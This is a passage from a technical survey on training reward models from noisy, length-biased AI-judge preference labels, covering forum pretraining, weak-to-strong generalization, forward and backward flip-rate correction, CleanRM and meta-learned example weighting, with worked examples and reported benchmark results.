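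The models learned to favour longer answers almost at once and learned the exceptions slowly, which is directly relevant to biased judges. Very early in training, a model matched 82% of the forum labels that favoured the longer answer, but only 57% of those that favoured the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose by about the same small amount with each doubling of the data.

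### What the forum stage adds to fine-tuning

The main test of the recipe was fine-tuning. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models with and without the forum stage, on three preference sets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, UltraFeedback supplied about 100,000 comparisons with AI labels, and a large open collection called RLHFlow has about 800,000. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion model in percent, without and then with the forum stage, after an adjustment for style:

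| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 83.14 → 89.76 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 87.89 → 87.47 |
| Arena users' preferences (PPE) | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |
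| Average change over all 18 tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The benefit of the forum stage shrinks as the second dataset grows. The stage lowered accuracy on one of the 18 tests when the second dataset had 7,000 pairs, on five when it had 100,000 and on seven when it had 800,000. One possible explanation is that the noisy stage supplies features that a large second dataset can teach by itself. But the three datasets also differ in who labelled them and what they cover, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

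Another comparison in the same results is more useful to a developer with a small trusted set. The model that went through the forum stage and then trained on 7,000 expert pairs beat the model trained on 100,000 AI-labelled pairs without the forum stage on 16 of the 18 tests. When neither model had the forum stage, the one trained on the 7,000 expert pairs did worse on most tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

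The model also lost some of what it had learned in the forum stage during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter model scored around 90% on a test of spotting factual errors inserted into chat answers. Afterwards it scored between 79% and 85%, depending on the dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features. A developer would want to keep the ability to spot factual errors, but the model lost part of it even when the second set came from trained annotators.

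The forum stage also improved chatbot performance on in-house tests. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same in-house preferences, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The forum stage raised the chatbot's in-house scores from 56.6 to 64.5 on coding and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. On Alpaca Eval, a public test with an AI judge, the score went from 90.9 to 91.0. AI judges also scored the in-house tests, but with a method that calls for conciseness, which the forum-trained models favour.

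### Why a model can surpass its labels

A reward model can do better than its noisy labels by averaging out their random errors. A strong language model may also do better because it already represents much of what the labels are meant to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a large model on labels from a much smaller one. They were interested in the distant problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, but the set-up is the same as the noisy stage.

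They first trained a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels, and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

share recovered = (student − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, the student 65% and the large model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. A strong model can surpass its noisy labels on preferences too, but most of the gap remains, and better labels could help close it.

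Two changes together raised recovery for reward models to between 30% and 40%. The first was to train the student to predict the text of the answers before showing it any labels, which is similar to the second loss that Askell and colleagues had found helpful. The second was to stop training when accuracy on correct labels peaked, because a student much larger than its teacher often improved at first and then began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues describe this second change as cheating, since the supervisors they imagine have no correct labels. A developer with a trusted set can hold back a few hundred of its labels to decide when to end the noisy stage.

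Burns and colleagues came closest to testing the whole recipe in an experiment on a selection of their language tasks. When they froze a large model and trained only a linear classifier on its internal state, using correct labels, accuracy was 72%. It rose to 78% when they first trained the whole model on the small model's noisy labels and then fitted the same kind of classifier with correct labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the noisy labels had therefore made the right distinction easier to read from the model's internal state, even though many of those labels were wrong. The experiment does not show how few correct labels would have been enough, and it did not include preference data.

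How much a student gains depends on the kind of errors in its labels. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. With random flips, students kept improving through training. With flips on the longest examples, students learned to reproduce the errors much faster than they learned the small model's natural mistakes. In an extreme version, they wrote the small model's label into the prompt, which made it trivial to copy, and average recovery fell from about 20% to almost nothing. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theoretical work with similar results, in which students surpass their teachers when they cannot fit the teachers' mistakes, and gain more as the mismatch between student and teacher grows. A length bias is easy to fit, so the length-biased judge is close to the worst case.

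Later studies have mostly added conditions. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) mathematically analyses a simplified reward model in which the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task. The weak model has learned one task, and its labels draw out features that the strong model has already learned. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers weak models that label data unlike their training data. It proposes using several weak models and having the strong model give more weight to whichever suits the data best.

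In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion parameters on labels from models with one to two billion, then tested them on other preference datasets of the same broad kind. Larger models that beat the smaller models that labeled their data on data like their training data sometimes did worse than them on these other datasets. The researchers suspect that training on weak labels pulls the network's features towards quirks of one dataset, so they penalize moving its internal state too far from that of the original language model.

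The penalty was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but a student trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A noisy stage may therefore look successful on held-out noisy pairs while damaging the features that the trusted stage depends on, and a developer can detect this only by testing on trusted pairs.

### Can 1,000 trusted pairs undo the length bias?

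When the judge's errors are random and there are enough noisy labels, the ranking is already right before the last stage, which only has to widen the compressed score differences.

The length-biased judge's errors are harder but still possible to correct. The ideal reward model trained on its labels always scores the longer answer higher, by 2.9 when that answer is better and by 0.2 when it is worse. Subtracting any amount between 0.2 and 2.9 from the longer answer's score would therefore make every ranking correct.

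Suppose the last stage changes only this one number. Minimising the ordinary loss on the expert's labels lowers the longer answer's score by about 1.0. The longer answer then scores 1.9 higher than the shorter one when it is better and 0.8 lower when it is worse, so the model ranks every pair correctly. Even 50 random trusted pairs would almost always be enough. The correction would be too small only if the shorter answer were better in five or fewer of them. The expected number is 15, and the chance of getting five or fewer is below one in 1,000.

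The calculation assumes that the noisy stage has separated the two kinds of pair. A model that has learned nothing except length scores the longer answer higher by 1.6 on every pair, since the judge favours the longer answer 83% of the time. Lowering that gap changes every pair by the same amount, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The early figures from WorldPM suggest that real models start out near this state and leave it slowly. WorldPM had millions of pairs from which to learn the exceptions, while the developer in the example has 20,000 noisy ones, so the result depends heavily on how well the original language model already recognises a good short answer.

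Whether this order helps also depends on the judge. The length-biased judge still responds to quality, because it picks the shorter answer far more often when that answer is better. A cruder judge that always picked the longer answer would be right on 70% of pairs, but its labels would contain no information about quality apart from length. Training on them first would not help the later training on the 1,000 trusted pairs, and might well do harm.

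A developer can check for separation before fine-tuning. In about 60 of 200 held-back trusted pairs, the better answer will be the shorter one. If the model's average preference for the longer answer is much weaker on those 60 pairs than on the other 140, the model has learned more than length from the noisy comparisons, and a modest correction should help a lot. If the two averages are about equal, the model will have to learn quality almost from scratch from the trusted pairs.

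Rarer biases are much harder to remove this way. If the judge also favoured confident but wrong answers to medical questions, and such questions made up 1% of the pairs, only about ten of the expert's 1,000 labels would cover them. Fine-tuning on the expert's labels would then do little to correct the bias.

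## Estimating the flip rates and correcting the loss

Fine-tuning on the expert's 1,000 labels at the end uses them only as training examples. The developer can also use them to measure how the judge errs, and then adjust the loss function for the noisy stage, when the reward model trains on the judge's other 20,000 labels.

### A table of flip rates

With doubly labelled pairs, the developer groups the pairs by the expert's verdict and counts how often the judge disagrees. For the length-biased judge the expected counts are:

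| Expert's verdict | Pairs | Judge disagrees | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Second answer better | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Longer answer better | 700 | 35 | 0.05 |
| Shorter answer better | 300 | 165 | 0.55 |

The top two rows and the bottom two rows describe the same 1,000 pairs. Random ordering puts the longer answer first half the time, so grouping by position mixes the two kinds of pair in equal proportions and gives a 20% error rate in both rows. A developer who grouped the pairs only by position would conclude that the judge errs at random. The table is useful only if it groups pairs by whatever causes the errors.

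The flip rates of real reward models can be just as unequal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) compared existing reward models with known answers, counting any score above zero as "correct". On school mathematics, one model accepted only 2% of wrong solutions but rejected 39% of right ones. On programming problems, another accepted 53% of wrong solutions and rejected 23% of right ones.

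### Forward correction

Let μ be the flip rate when the longer answer is truly better, and ν the flip rate when the shorter one is. If the reward model gives the longer answer a probability p of being better, the judge should choose it with probability

noisy p = (1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p)

Forward correction computes the loss from this converted prediction. The loss is −log(noisy p) when the judge chose the longer answer and −log(1 − noisy p) when it chose the shorter one. The reward model's scores still determine p, and after training the developer drops the conversion and uses the scores directly. The flip-aware losses of Wang, Liu and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues are forward corrections with μ = ν.

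The formula also runs in reverse. Given the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer, the true share is

true share = (noisy share − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The length-biased judge chooses the longer answer in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 55% = 83% of pairs. With a single flip rate of 20%, the formula gives (0.83 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.05 as the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, which is impossible. With the separate rates, it gives the correct share, (0.83 − 0.55)/0.4 = 0.70. An impossible share is a sign that the table is wrong, and the developer can compute it without more labels.

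The separate rates also correct the rankings. When the shorter answer is better, the judge chooses the longer one 55% of the time, and the formula converts that rate to (0.55 − 0.55)/0.4 = 0. When the longer answer is better, the judge chooses it 95% of the time, and the formula gives (0.95 − 0.55)/0.4 = 1. The correction therefore works even on pairs where most of the judge's labels are wrong. No method could guarantee this from the noisy labels alone.

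Like fine-tuning last, this correction works only if the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart. If the model has learned only about length, the correction lowers its preference for the longer answer from 83% to 70% on every pair, so it still always prefers the longer answer.

Errors in the table matter too, though 1,000 trusted labels are enough here. The estimate of ν uses the roughly 300 trusted pairs whose shorter answer is better, and its standard error is 0.03. If the estimate is off by two standard errors, the recovered share is between 65% and 74%. With only 50 trusted labels, there would be only about 15 such pairs, and the standard error would be 0.13.

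### Backward correction

Backward correction leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss. The aim is to find two replacement losses, one for each verdict the judge might give, whose average over the judge's flips equals the ordinary loss on the expert's label. Write L(long) and L(short) for the ordinary losses when the label favours the longer or the shorter answer, and C(long) and C(short) for the replacements. If the longer answer is truly better, the judge says so with probability 1 − μ, which gives the first equation. The second covers the other case:

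(1 − μ) C(long) + μ C(short) = L(long)

ν C(long) + (1 − ν) C(short) = L(short)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtracting, eliminates C(short). The remaining factor, (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, simplifies to 1 − μ − ν. The solution is

C(long) = [(1 − ν) L(long) − μ L(short)] / (1 − μ − ν)

C(short) = [(1 − μ) L(short) − ν L(long)] / (1 − μ − ν)

With both flip rates at 0.2, the corrected loss multiplies the loss on the observed label by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and the loss on the opposite label by −0.33. Suppose the model scores answer A one point above answer B, and A is truly better. The ordinary loss is 0.31 on the true label and 1.31 on the opposite one. If the judge's label is right, the corrected loss is 1.33 × 0.31 − 0.33 × 1.31 = −0.02, and if the label is flipped, it is 1.65. The judge is right 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × −0.02 + 0.2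 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

The weights for the length-biased judge depend on its verdict. When it picks the longer answer, the loss for that label gets a weight of 1.13 and the loss for the opposite label gets −0.13. When it picks the shorter answer, the weights are 2.38 and −1.38. Verdicts for the shorter answer count about twice as much because the judge gives them too rarely.

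Label smoothing is easy to confuse with backward correction, but it gives the opposite label a positive weight instead of a negative one. It weights the observed label 0.8 and the opposite label +0.2, which pulls the two scores together rather than pushing them apart. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) compared the two methods on film reviews with 40% of the preference labels flipped at random. They trained reward models and then policies to write positive reviews, and a separate sentiment model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing, 0.94 with backward correction and 0.99 with clean labels.

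### The price of an unbiased loss

The corrected loss is right on average but noisier on each pair. For a uniform flip rate e and a score difference of 1, its standard deviation is √(e(1 − e))/(1 − 2e):

| Flip rate | Weight on observed label | Weight on opposite label | Standard deviation of one pair's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
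| 0.40 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.45 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 |
| 0.49 | 25.50 | −24.50 | 25.00 |

The quantity being estimated is 0.31 in every row. At a flip rate of 0.5, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the formula divides by zero. With separate rates, the division by zero occurs whenever μ + ν = 1, as it does for a judge that always picks the longer answer (μ = 0, ν = 1). The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training with the corrected loss needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as training on clean labels, the same factor given earlier for random flips.

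Negative weights cause a second problem. At a flip rate of 0.2, once the labelled winner's score is well above the loser's, each further point of difference lowers the corrected loss by about a third of a point, without limit. This does no harm on average over many similar pairs, because flipped labels push the scores the other way. But a large network that memorises individual pairs can keep lowering the loss by inflating score differences. Forward correction avoids this because its loss is never negative.

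Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) named the two corrections in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They prove that with the right table and unlimited data, both lead to the model that clean labels would have produced. Backward correction has the stronger guarantee, since its average loss equals the clean-label loss for every model, not only the best one. But forward correction usually did better in their experiments, and they suspect that inverting the table or changing the shape of the loss caused numerical problems for backward correction. If the inverse is unstable, they suggest blending the table with one that has no flips, which adds some bias but makes the weights smaller.

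The most relevant test used film reviews with two possible labels, which were flipped 5% of the time in one direction and 40% in the other. When the true flip rates were known, backward correction raised one network's accuracy from 58.1% to 82.1%, and forward correction raised it to 80.9%. In a second network, backward correction raised accuracy from 71.4% to 83.6% and forward correction raised it to 84.7%, so neither method was clearly better.

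Gains on natural errors were far smaller. Patrini and colleagues also used a million photographs of clothing with labels taken from the web, and built the table from photographs that had both a web label and a checked one. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on them gave 80.4%. They did not fine-tune the uncorrected network, so we can't tell how much of the final accuracy came from the correction. Real errors depend on much more than the item's category, and one table cannot represent that.

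El Mansouri and colleagues apply the backward formula to rewards instead of labels while training a policy. They tested this with a simplified form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Accuracy rose in all six of their comparisons with existing reward models, with the largest gain on school mathematics, from 52.5% to 59.2%. However, they used one pair of flip rates for all prompts, so subtracting the group average cancels everything in the formula except the division by 1 − μ − ν. For the reward model in the mathematics comparison, this multiplies every reward difference by 1.7. The developer could get the same effect by weakening the divergence penalty, so the gain may have little to do with correcting errors.

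### Gold loss correction: a table without doubly labelled pairs

When no pair has both labels, the developer cannot count disagreements. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, solved this with gold loss correction, named after "gold standard" labels:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels, so that it predicts what the noisy labeller would say.
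2. Run it on the trusted items, and average its predicted probabilities separately for each true label. Each average is a row of the flip-rate table.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets, with forward correction on the noisy labels and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

The averages in the second step must use the classifier's predicted probabilities. A classifier that accurately models the length-biased judge predicts "longer" with probability 0.95 when the longer response is better and 0.55 when the shorter one is, so averaging within each group gives the right flip rates, 0.05 and 0.55. If we count only its most likely verdict, it predicts "longer" every time, so the estimated flip rates are 0 and 1 and the correction divides by zero. Hendrycks and colleagues found this distortion in practice, and tables built from most likely verdicts usually gave less accurate classifiers.

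The method depends on how well the first classifier imitates the labeller. If the classifier has learned only that the judge favours length, it predicts 0.83 for every pair, and the estimated rates are 0.17 and 0.83, which also add up to 1. Doubly labelled pairs avoid this problem because the table comes from the judge's actual verdicts.

On film reviews with 5% trusted labels, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the error over eleven levels of label corruption. When they replaced some labels with random ones, so that the flip rate never passed 50%, correcting the loss lowered the average error only from 26.7% to 25.0%. When they let the flip rate rise to 100%, correction lowered the average error from 49.2% to 25.2%, while training on the trusted labels alone gave 36.9%. Most of the benefit came from cases where most labels were wrong.

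They also used labels from a poorly trained image classifier, which is closer to an AI judge. Those labels were right only 40% of the time, yet a network trained on them without correction had an error of 28.3%. Gold loss correction with 1% trusted labels lowered it to 26.9%. With 10% trusted labels, the error was 25.9% without correction and 19.2% with it, although the 19.2% includes the benefit of training on the trusted labels directly.

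### CleanRM: a separate flip rate for every answer

A table gives every item with the same true label the same flip rate, but a judge may be reliable on simple requests and unreliable on subtle ones. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two rates separately for each item. Its items are single answers rated good (1) or bad (0) instead of preference pairs, so μ is now the chance that a good answer is labeled 0, and ν the chance that a bad one is labeled 1. The trusted and noisy sets share no items.

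1. A small network reads a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. It has two outputs, the estimated μ and ν for that item.
2. The method turns each noisy label r into a recovered label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. For a good answer these average to 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and for a bad answer they average to 0.
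3. Optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match one collection to another, pairs the noisy items with the trusted ones. A match is cheap when the two texts have similar representations and the recovered label is close to the trusted label.
4. Training adjusts the flip-rate network to lower the total cost of the matching, and repeats the first three steps.
5. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with the backward-corrected loss, using each item's own estimated rates.

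The matching assumes that similar answers deserve similar labels. If noisy items that resemble good trusted answers often have the label 0, the network should raise its estimate of μ for those items.

The theory behind the fourth step has a gap. A noisy label of 1 becomes a recovered label of 1 or more, and a noisy label of 0 becomes 0 or less. Lowering both estimated flip rates to zero would therefore bring every recovered label closer to any trusted label, whether the noisy label is right or wrong. This means that the label part of the matching cost, taken alone, is smallest when the network estimates flip rates of zero. Pan and colleagues rescale the costs within each batch, which changes this effect. But their proof that the estimates converge to the true rates uses recovered labels averaged over the flips, while each item in training has only one noisy label. The proof also assumes that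 both good and bad answers occur in every small neighbourhood of similar texts. The case for the estimator therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### What CleanRM's experiments found

Pan and colleagues ran their experiments on three public datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They turned each dataset's ratings into good or bad labels and set aside 5% of the training data as trusted. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated answers, so its trusted set has fewer than 1,900. To add noise, they scored each answer with a reward model trained on the clean data, then flipped some of the remaining labels at rates that depended on the score.

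The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | Uses trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold loss correction | yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
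| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one overall flip rate | yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | yes | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Among more than twenty methods, CleanRM had the highest R² and the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but it did not have the lowest absolute error on any of them. Absolute error matters less here because, with labels of 0 and 1, it rewards extreme predictions even when the right answer is uncertain.

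Replacing the item-by-item rates with one overall rate removed a little under half of the gain over no correction on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and about three quarters on PKU-SafeRLHF. A large drop is expected when the simulated rates vary by item. Replacing backward with forward correction also lowered accuracy, the reverse of what Patrini and colleagues usually found. Pan and colleagues attribute backward correction's advantage to its unbiased loss, but both corrections should reach the same model given correct rates and enough data. The result may therefore not hold in other set-ups, and developers would do well to compare both corrections on held-back trusted labels.

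Methods that use trusted labels did not always do better than methods that don't. On HelpSteer, seven of the eight earlier methods that use them scored below SelectiveRM, which uses none. Gold loss correction did worse than most of the methods without trusted labels. Its table has only two flip rates, while the simulated errors vary by answer. In this test, a good assumption about the errors helped more than having 5% trusted labels and a poor assumption.

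On UltraFeedback, accuracy stopped improving once training used about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. The extra trusted labels made almost no difference at a flip rate of 5% but clearly helped at 15%. On PKU-SafeRLHF they helped little at a flip rate of 20%, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the noisy labels had become the limiting factor. R² on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47 even with a fifth of the trusted set and a 20% flip rate.

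These figures probably overstate how well the method would work with a real judge. The simulated flip rates depend on a reward model's score, which a network given similar representations can learn from few examples. A real judge's errors may depend on facts that those representations barely capture, such as whether a citation exists. The gains were much smaller on the clothing photographs, where the label errors are real.

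The clean labels are also less trustworthy than an expert's. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so success on that dataset means recovering one AI judge's opinions after they have been deliberately corrupted. In their earlier SelectiveRM work, Pan and colleagues justified treating these three datasets as ground truth because an error-finding program flagged only a small share of the labels, but labels from a consistently biased judge would also pass that test.

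The starting model also helped. For the main table, every method began with a language model that other developers had already trained as a reward model, so it was already partly trained to recognize good answers. When Pan and colleagues started from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters instead, CleanRM still came first on PKU-SafeRLHF, but its lead over TrainRef shrank from 0.032 to between 0.010 and 0.017.

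Finally, they used the reward models to train two policies with GRPO, for 20 updates each, and tested the policies on prompts designed to elicit harmful content. An AI judge marked each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the share marked safe on three sets of such prompts:

| Policy and test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
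| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The improvement is consistent and is the best evidence that the correction affects behaviour and not just prediction error. But the judge counts any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would get a perfect score. The tests do not measure whether the policies stayed helpful on harmless requests.

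### From single answers to pairs

Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. The corrected loss applies to pairs unchanged, since the two equations need only two possible labels. Estimating the flip rates is harder, because they must depend on both answers and their order. For example, the length-biased judge has flip rates of 0.05 and 0.55 when the first answer is longer, and 0.55 and 0.05 when the second is longer.

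Xu and colleagues already estimate a flip rate for each pair, but without trusted labels. They train the policy for a while, fit the flip model to what it has learned, and then alternate between updating the two. If the policy has learned the judge's bias by then, the flip model will be biased in the same way.

Pairs labelled by both the expert and the judge allow a simpler method. The developer can fit one small model to predict when the judge disagrees with the expert on pairs where the expert chose the first answer, and another for pairs where the expert chose the second. The inputs should include the signed difference in length (the first answer's length minus the second's), which Xu and colleagues' features leave out. With 1,000 such pairs, each model has about 500 examples to learn from, about 100 of them disagreements. That is enough for only a handful of features, so the developer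 has to choose them well. Any bias unrelated to those features will remain in the labels.

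## Weighting noisy examples by how much they help on trusted ones

In example weighting, the developer gives each noisy pair a weight, trains the reward model on the weighted pairs, and measures its loss on the trusted pairs. The developer then raises a noisy pair's weight if it helped reduce that loss and lowers it otherwise. Unlike loss correction, this method doesn't require a model of how the judge errs.

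### Two nested problems

A weight multiplies a pair's loss, so a pair with weight 2 counts as two copies and a pair with weight 0 drops out. To choose the weights, the developer has to solve one problem inside another:

inner problem: find the parameters θ(w) that minimise the sum of wᵢ × (loss on noisy pair i)

outer problem: choose weights w ≥ 0 that minimise the average loss of θ(w) on the trusted pairs

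This method uses the trusted pairs only to determine how much each noisy pair counts in training the reward model, so no pair needs both a trusted and a noisy label.

Positive weights are enough to undo a strong bias. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that weighting shifts the ideal score difference between two answers by the logarithm of the ratio between the weight on labels for one answer and the weight on labels for the other. In the running example, the ideal model trained on the length-biased judge's labels scores the longer answer higher by 2.9 when it is better and by 0.2 when it is worse. If the developer counts every label for the shorter answer five times, both differences fall by log 5, or about 1.6, to 1.3 and −1.4, and the model ranks every pair correctly. Any factor between 1.22 and 19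 would work.

This rule raises the weight of 3,400 labels, of which 700 are wrong. A label gets a high weight when training on it helps the model on the trusted examples, and some wrong labels help the model too.

### Looking one training step ahead

The developer does not know the right factor, or even that length is the problem, and has to find the weights from the trusted loss. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, made this affordable by looking only one training step ahead. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If η is the learning rate, each unit of weight on noisy pair i changes the trusted loss after the step by approximately

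−η × (gradient of the trusted loss · gradient of pair i's loss)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A pair helps when its gradient points roughly the same way as the trusted gradient.

For example, a reward model might have two parameters, one that multiplies an answer's length and one that multiplies its accuracy. Both start at zero, and η is 0.1. The trusted loss before the step is 0.693.

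| Pair | Labelled winner compared with the loser | Gradient (length, accuracy) | Trusted loss after a step on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted pair | 1 unit shorter, 1 unit more accurate | (0.5, −0.5) | |
| Noisy pair P | 2 units longer, 1 unit less accurate | (−1, 0.5) | 0.771 |
| Noisy pair Q | 0.5 units longer, 1 unit more accurate | (−0.25, −0.5) | 0.681 |

The dot product with the trusted gradient is −0.75 for P and 0.125 for Q. The formula therefore predicts changes of +0.075 and −0.0125, close to the actual changes of +0.078 and −0.012. Ren and colleagues repeat the calculation for every batch. They give weight zero to the pairs that would do harm, scale the other weights to sum to one, and then take the real training step. In this example, Q would get all the weight. This method makes training take about three times as long as usual.

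They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after making 40% of the training labels wrong. The method used 1,000 clean images in the test with random errors and 100 in the test with one-class errors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Wrong labels spread over all classes | Wrong labels all in one class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 68.0 | 59.5 |
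| No weights, then fine-tuning on clean images | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 69.5 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 86.7 |

Random weights did almost as well as learned ones when the label errors were random. Ren and colleagues suspect they act as a strong regulariser, which makes memorising harder. Learned weights were clearly better than random ones when the errors were systematic. Even then, fine-tuning closed most of the gap with learned weights, reaching 85.2% accuracy, if training on the noisy labels stopped early. The advantage of weighting was largest when clean images were very scarce. With one-class errors, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning needed around 1,000 clean images to match it.

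*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a small network that converts an example's current loss into its weight. When labels were wrong at random, the network learned to give large losses small weights, because a label with very low probability under the model is probably wrong. When some classes were rare, it learned to give large losses large weights, because rare examples have large losses and need more emphasis. The second pattern suits the length-biased judge, since the labels that favor shorter answers have the larger losses. No fixed rule about losses suits both judges, but we can use a trusted set to tell which pattern fits.

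At a 40% error rate on CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net was more accurate than gold loss correction when the errors were random (89.3% to 88.3%). Gold loss correction was more accurate when labels were flipped to particular similar classes (88.9% to 87.5%). Its table of flip rates describes such errors better than Meta-Weight-Net's weights, which depend only on the loss.

Results on preference data are mixed. In tests by Pan and colleagues on HelpSteer with 5% trusted labels, Meta-Weight-Net reached an R² of 0.062, better than no correction but far below their own CleanRM. Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random, then learned weights for DPO. With 20% of labels flipped on Reddit summaries, the weights averaged 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped on Anthropic's dialogue data, they averaged 0.52 and 0.50, so they hardly separated the two groups.

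The main method of Qu and colleagues uses no trusted labels. It favours example weights that make the model rank a pair the same way after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. This worked about as well as using clean pairs, perhaps partly because a small clean set may not be representative. But it cannot detect a length bias, because a model that always prefers the longer answer will rank the pair the same way whatever happens to the prompt.

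### Following the effect through a whole run

A one-step calculation doesn't account for what happens to a change later in training. Suppose a pair changes one parameter, and every later step reverses 10% of the remaining change. After 20 steps, 12% is left. If every later step reverses only 0.1%, 98% is left. The one-step formula gives both changes the same value.

A metagradient measures the effect at the end of training instead. For plain gradient descent, the effect of pair i's weight is

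−η × sum over steps t of (final trusted gradient, carried back to step t · gradient of pair i at step t)

Carrying the gradient back to step t means adjusting it for how much of a change made at that step remains after each later step. The calculation therefore goes through the training run in reverse.

To do this, a program needs the model's state at every step, and storing all those states takes too much space for a large model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, store a few states and recreate the others by replaying parts of the run. For a run of 1,000 steps, storing around 30 states at a time would require about four times the original training computation. They also found that metagradients of ordinary training runs are often infinite or useless, because the final model responds erratically to small changes in the set-up. The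 training procedure may need adjusting before its metagradients are useful.

Driss and colleagues use metagradients to weight the training data of reward models:

1. Give every noisy pair a weight of 1, and start from the initial language model.
2. Divide a pass over the noisy pairs into segments, usually ten, and train on one segment with the current weights.
3. Compute the metagradient of the trusted loss through that segment.
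4. Move each weight in the direction that lowers the trusted loss, and replace any negative weight with zero.
5. Continue with the next segment. After the last one, reset the model, keep the weights and begin another pass.

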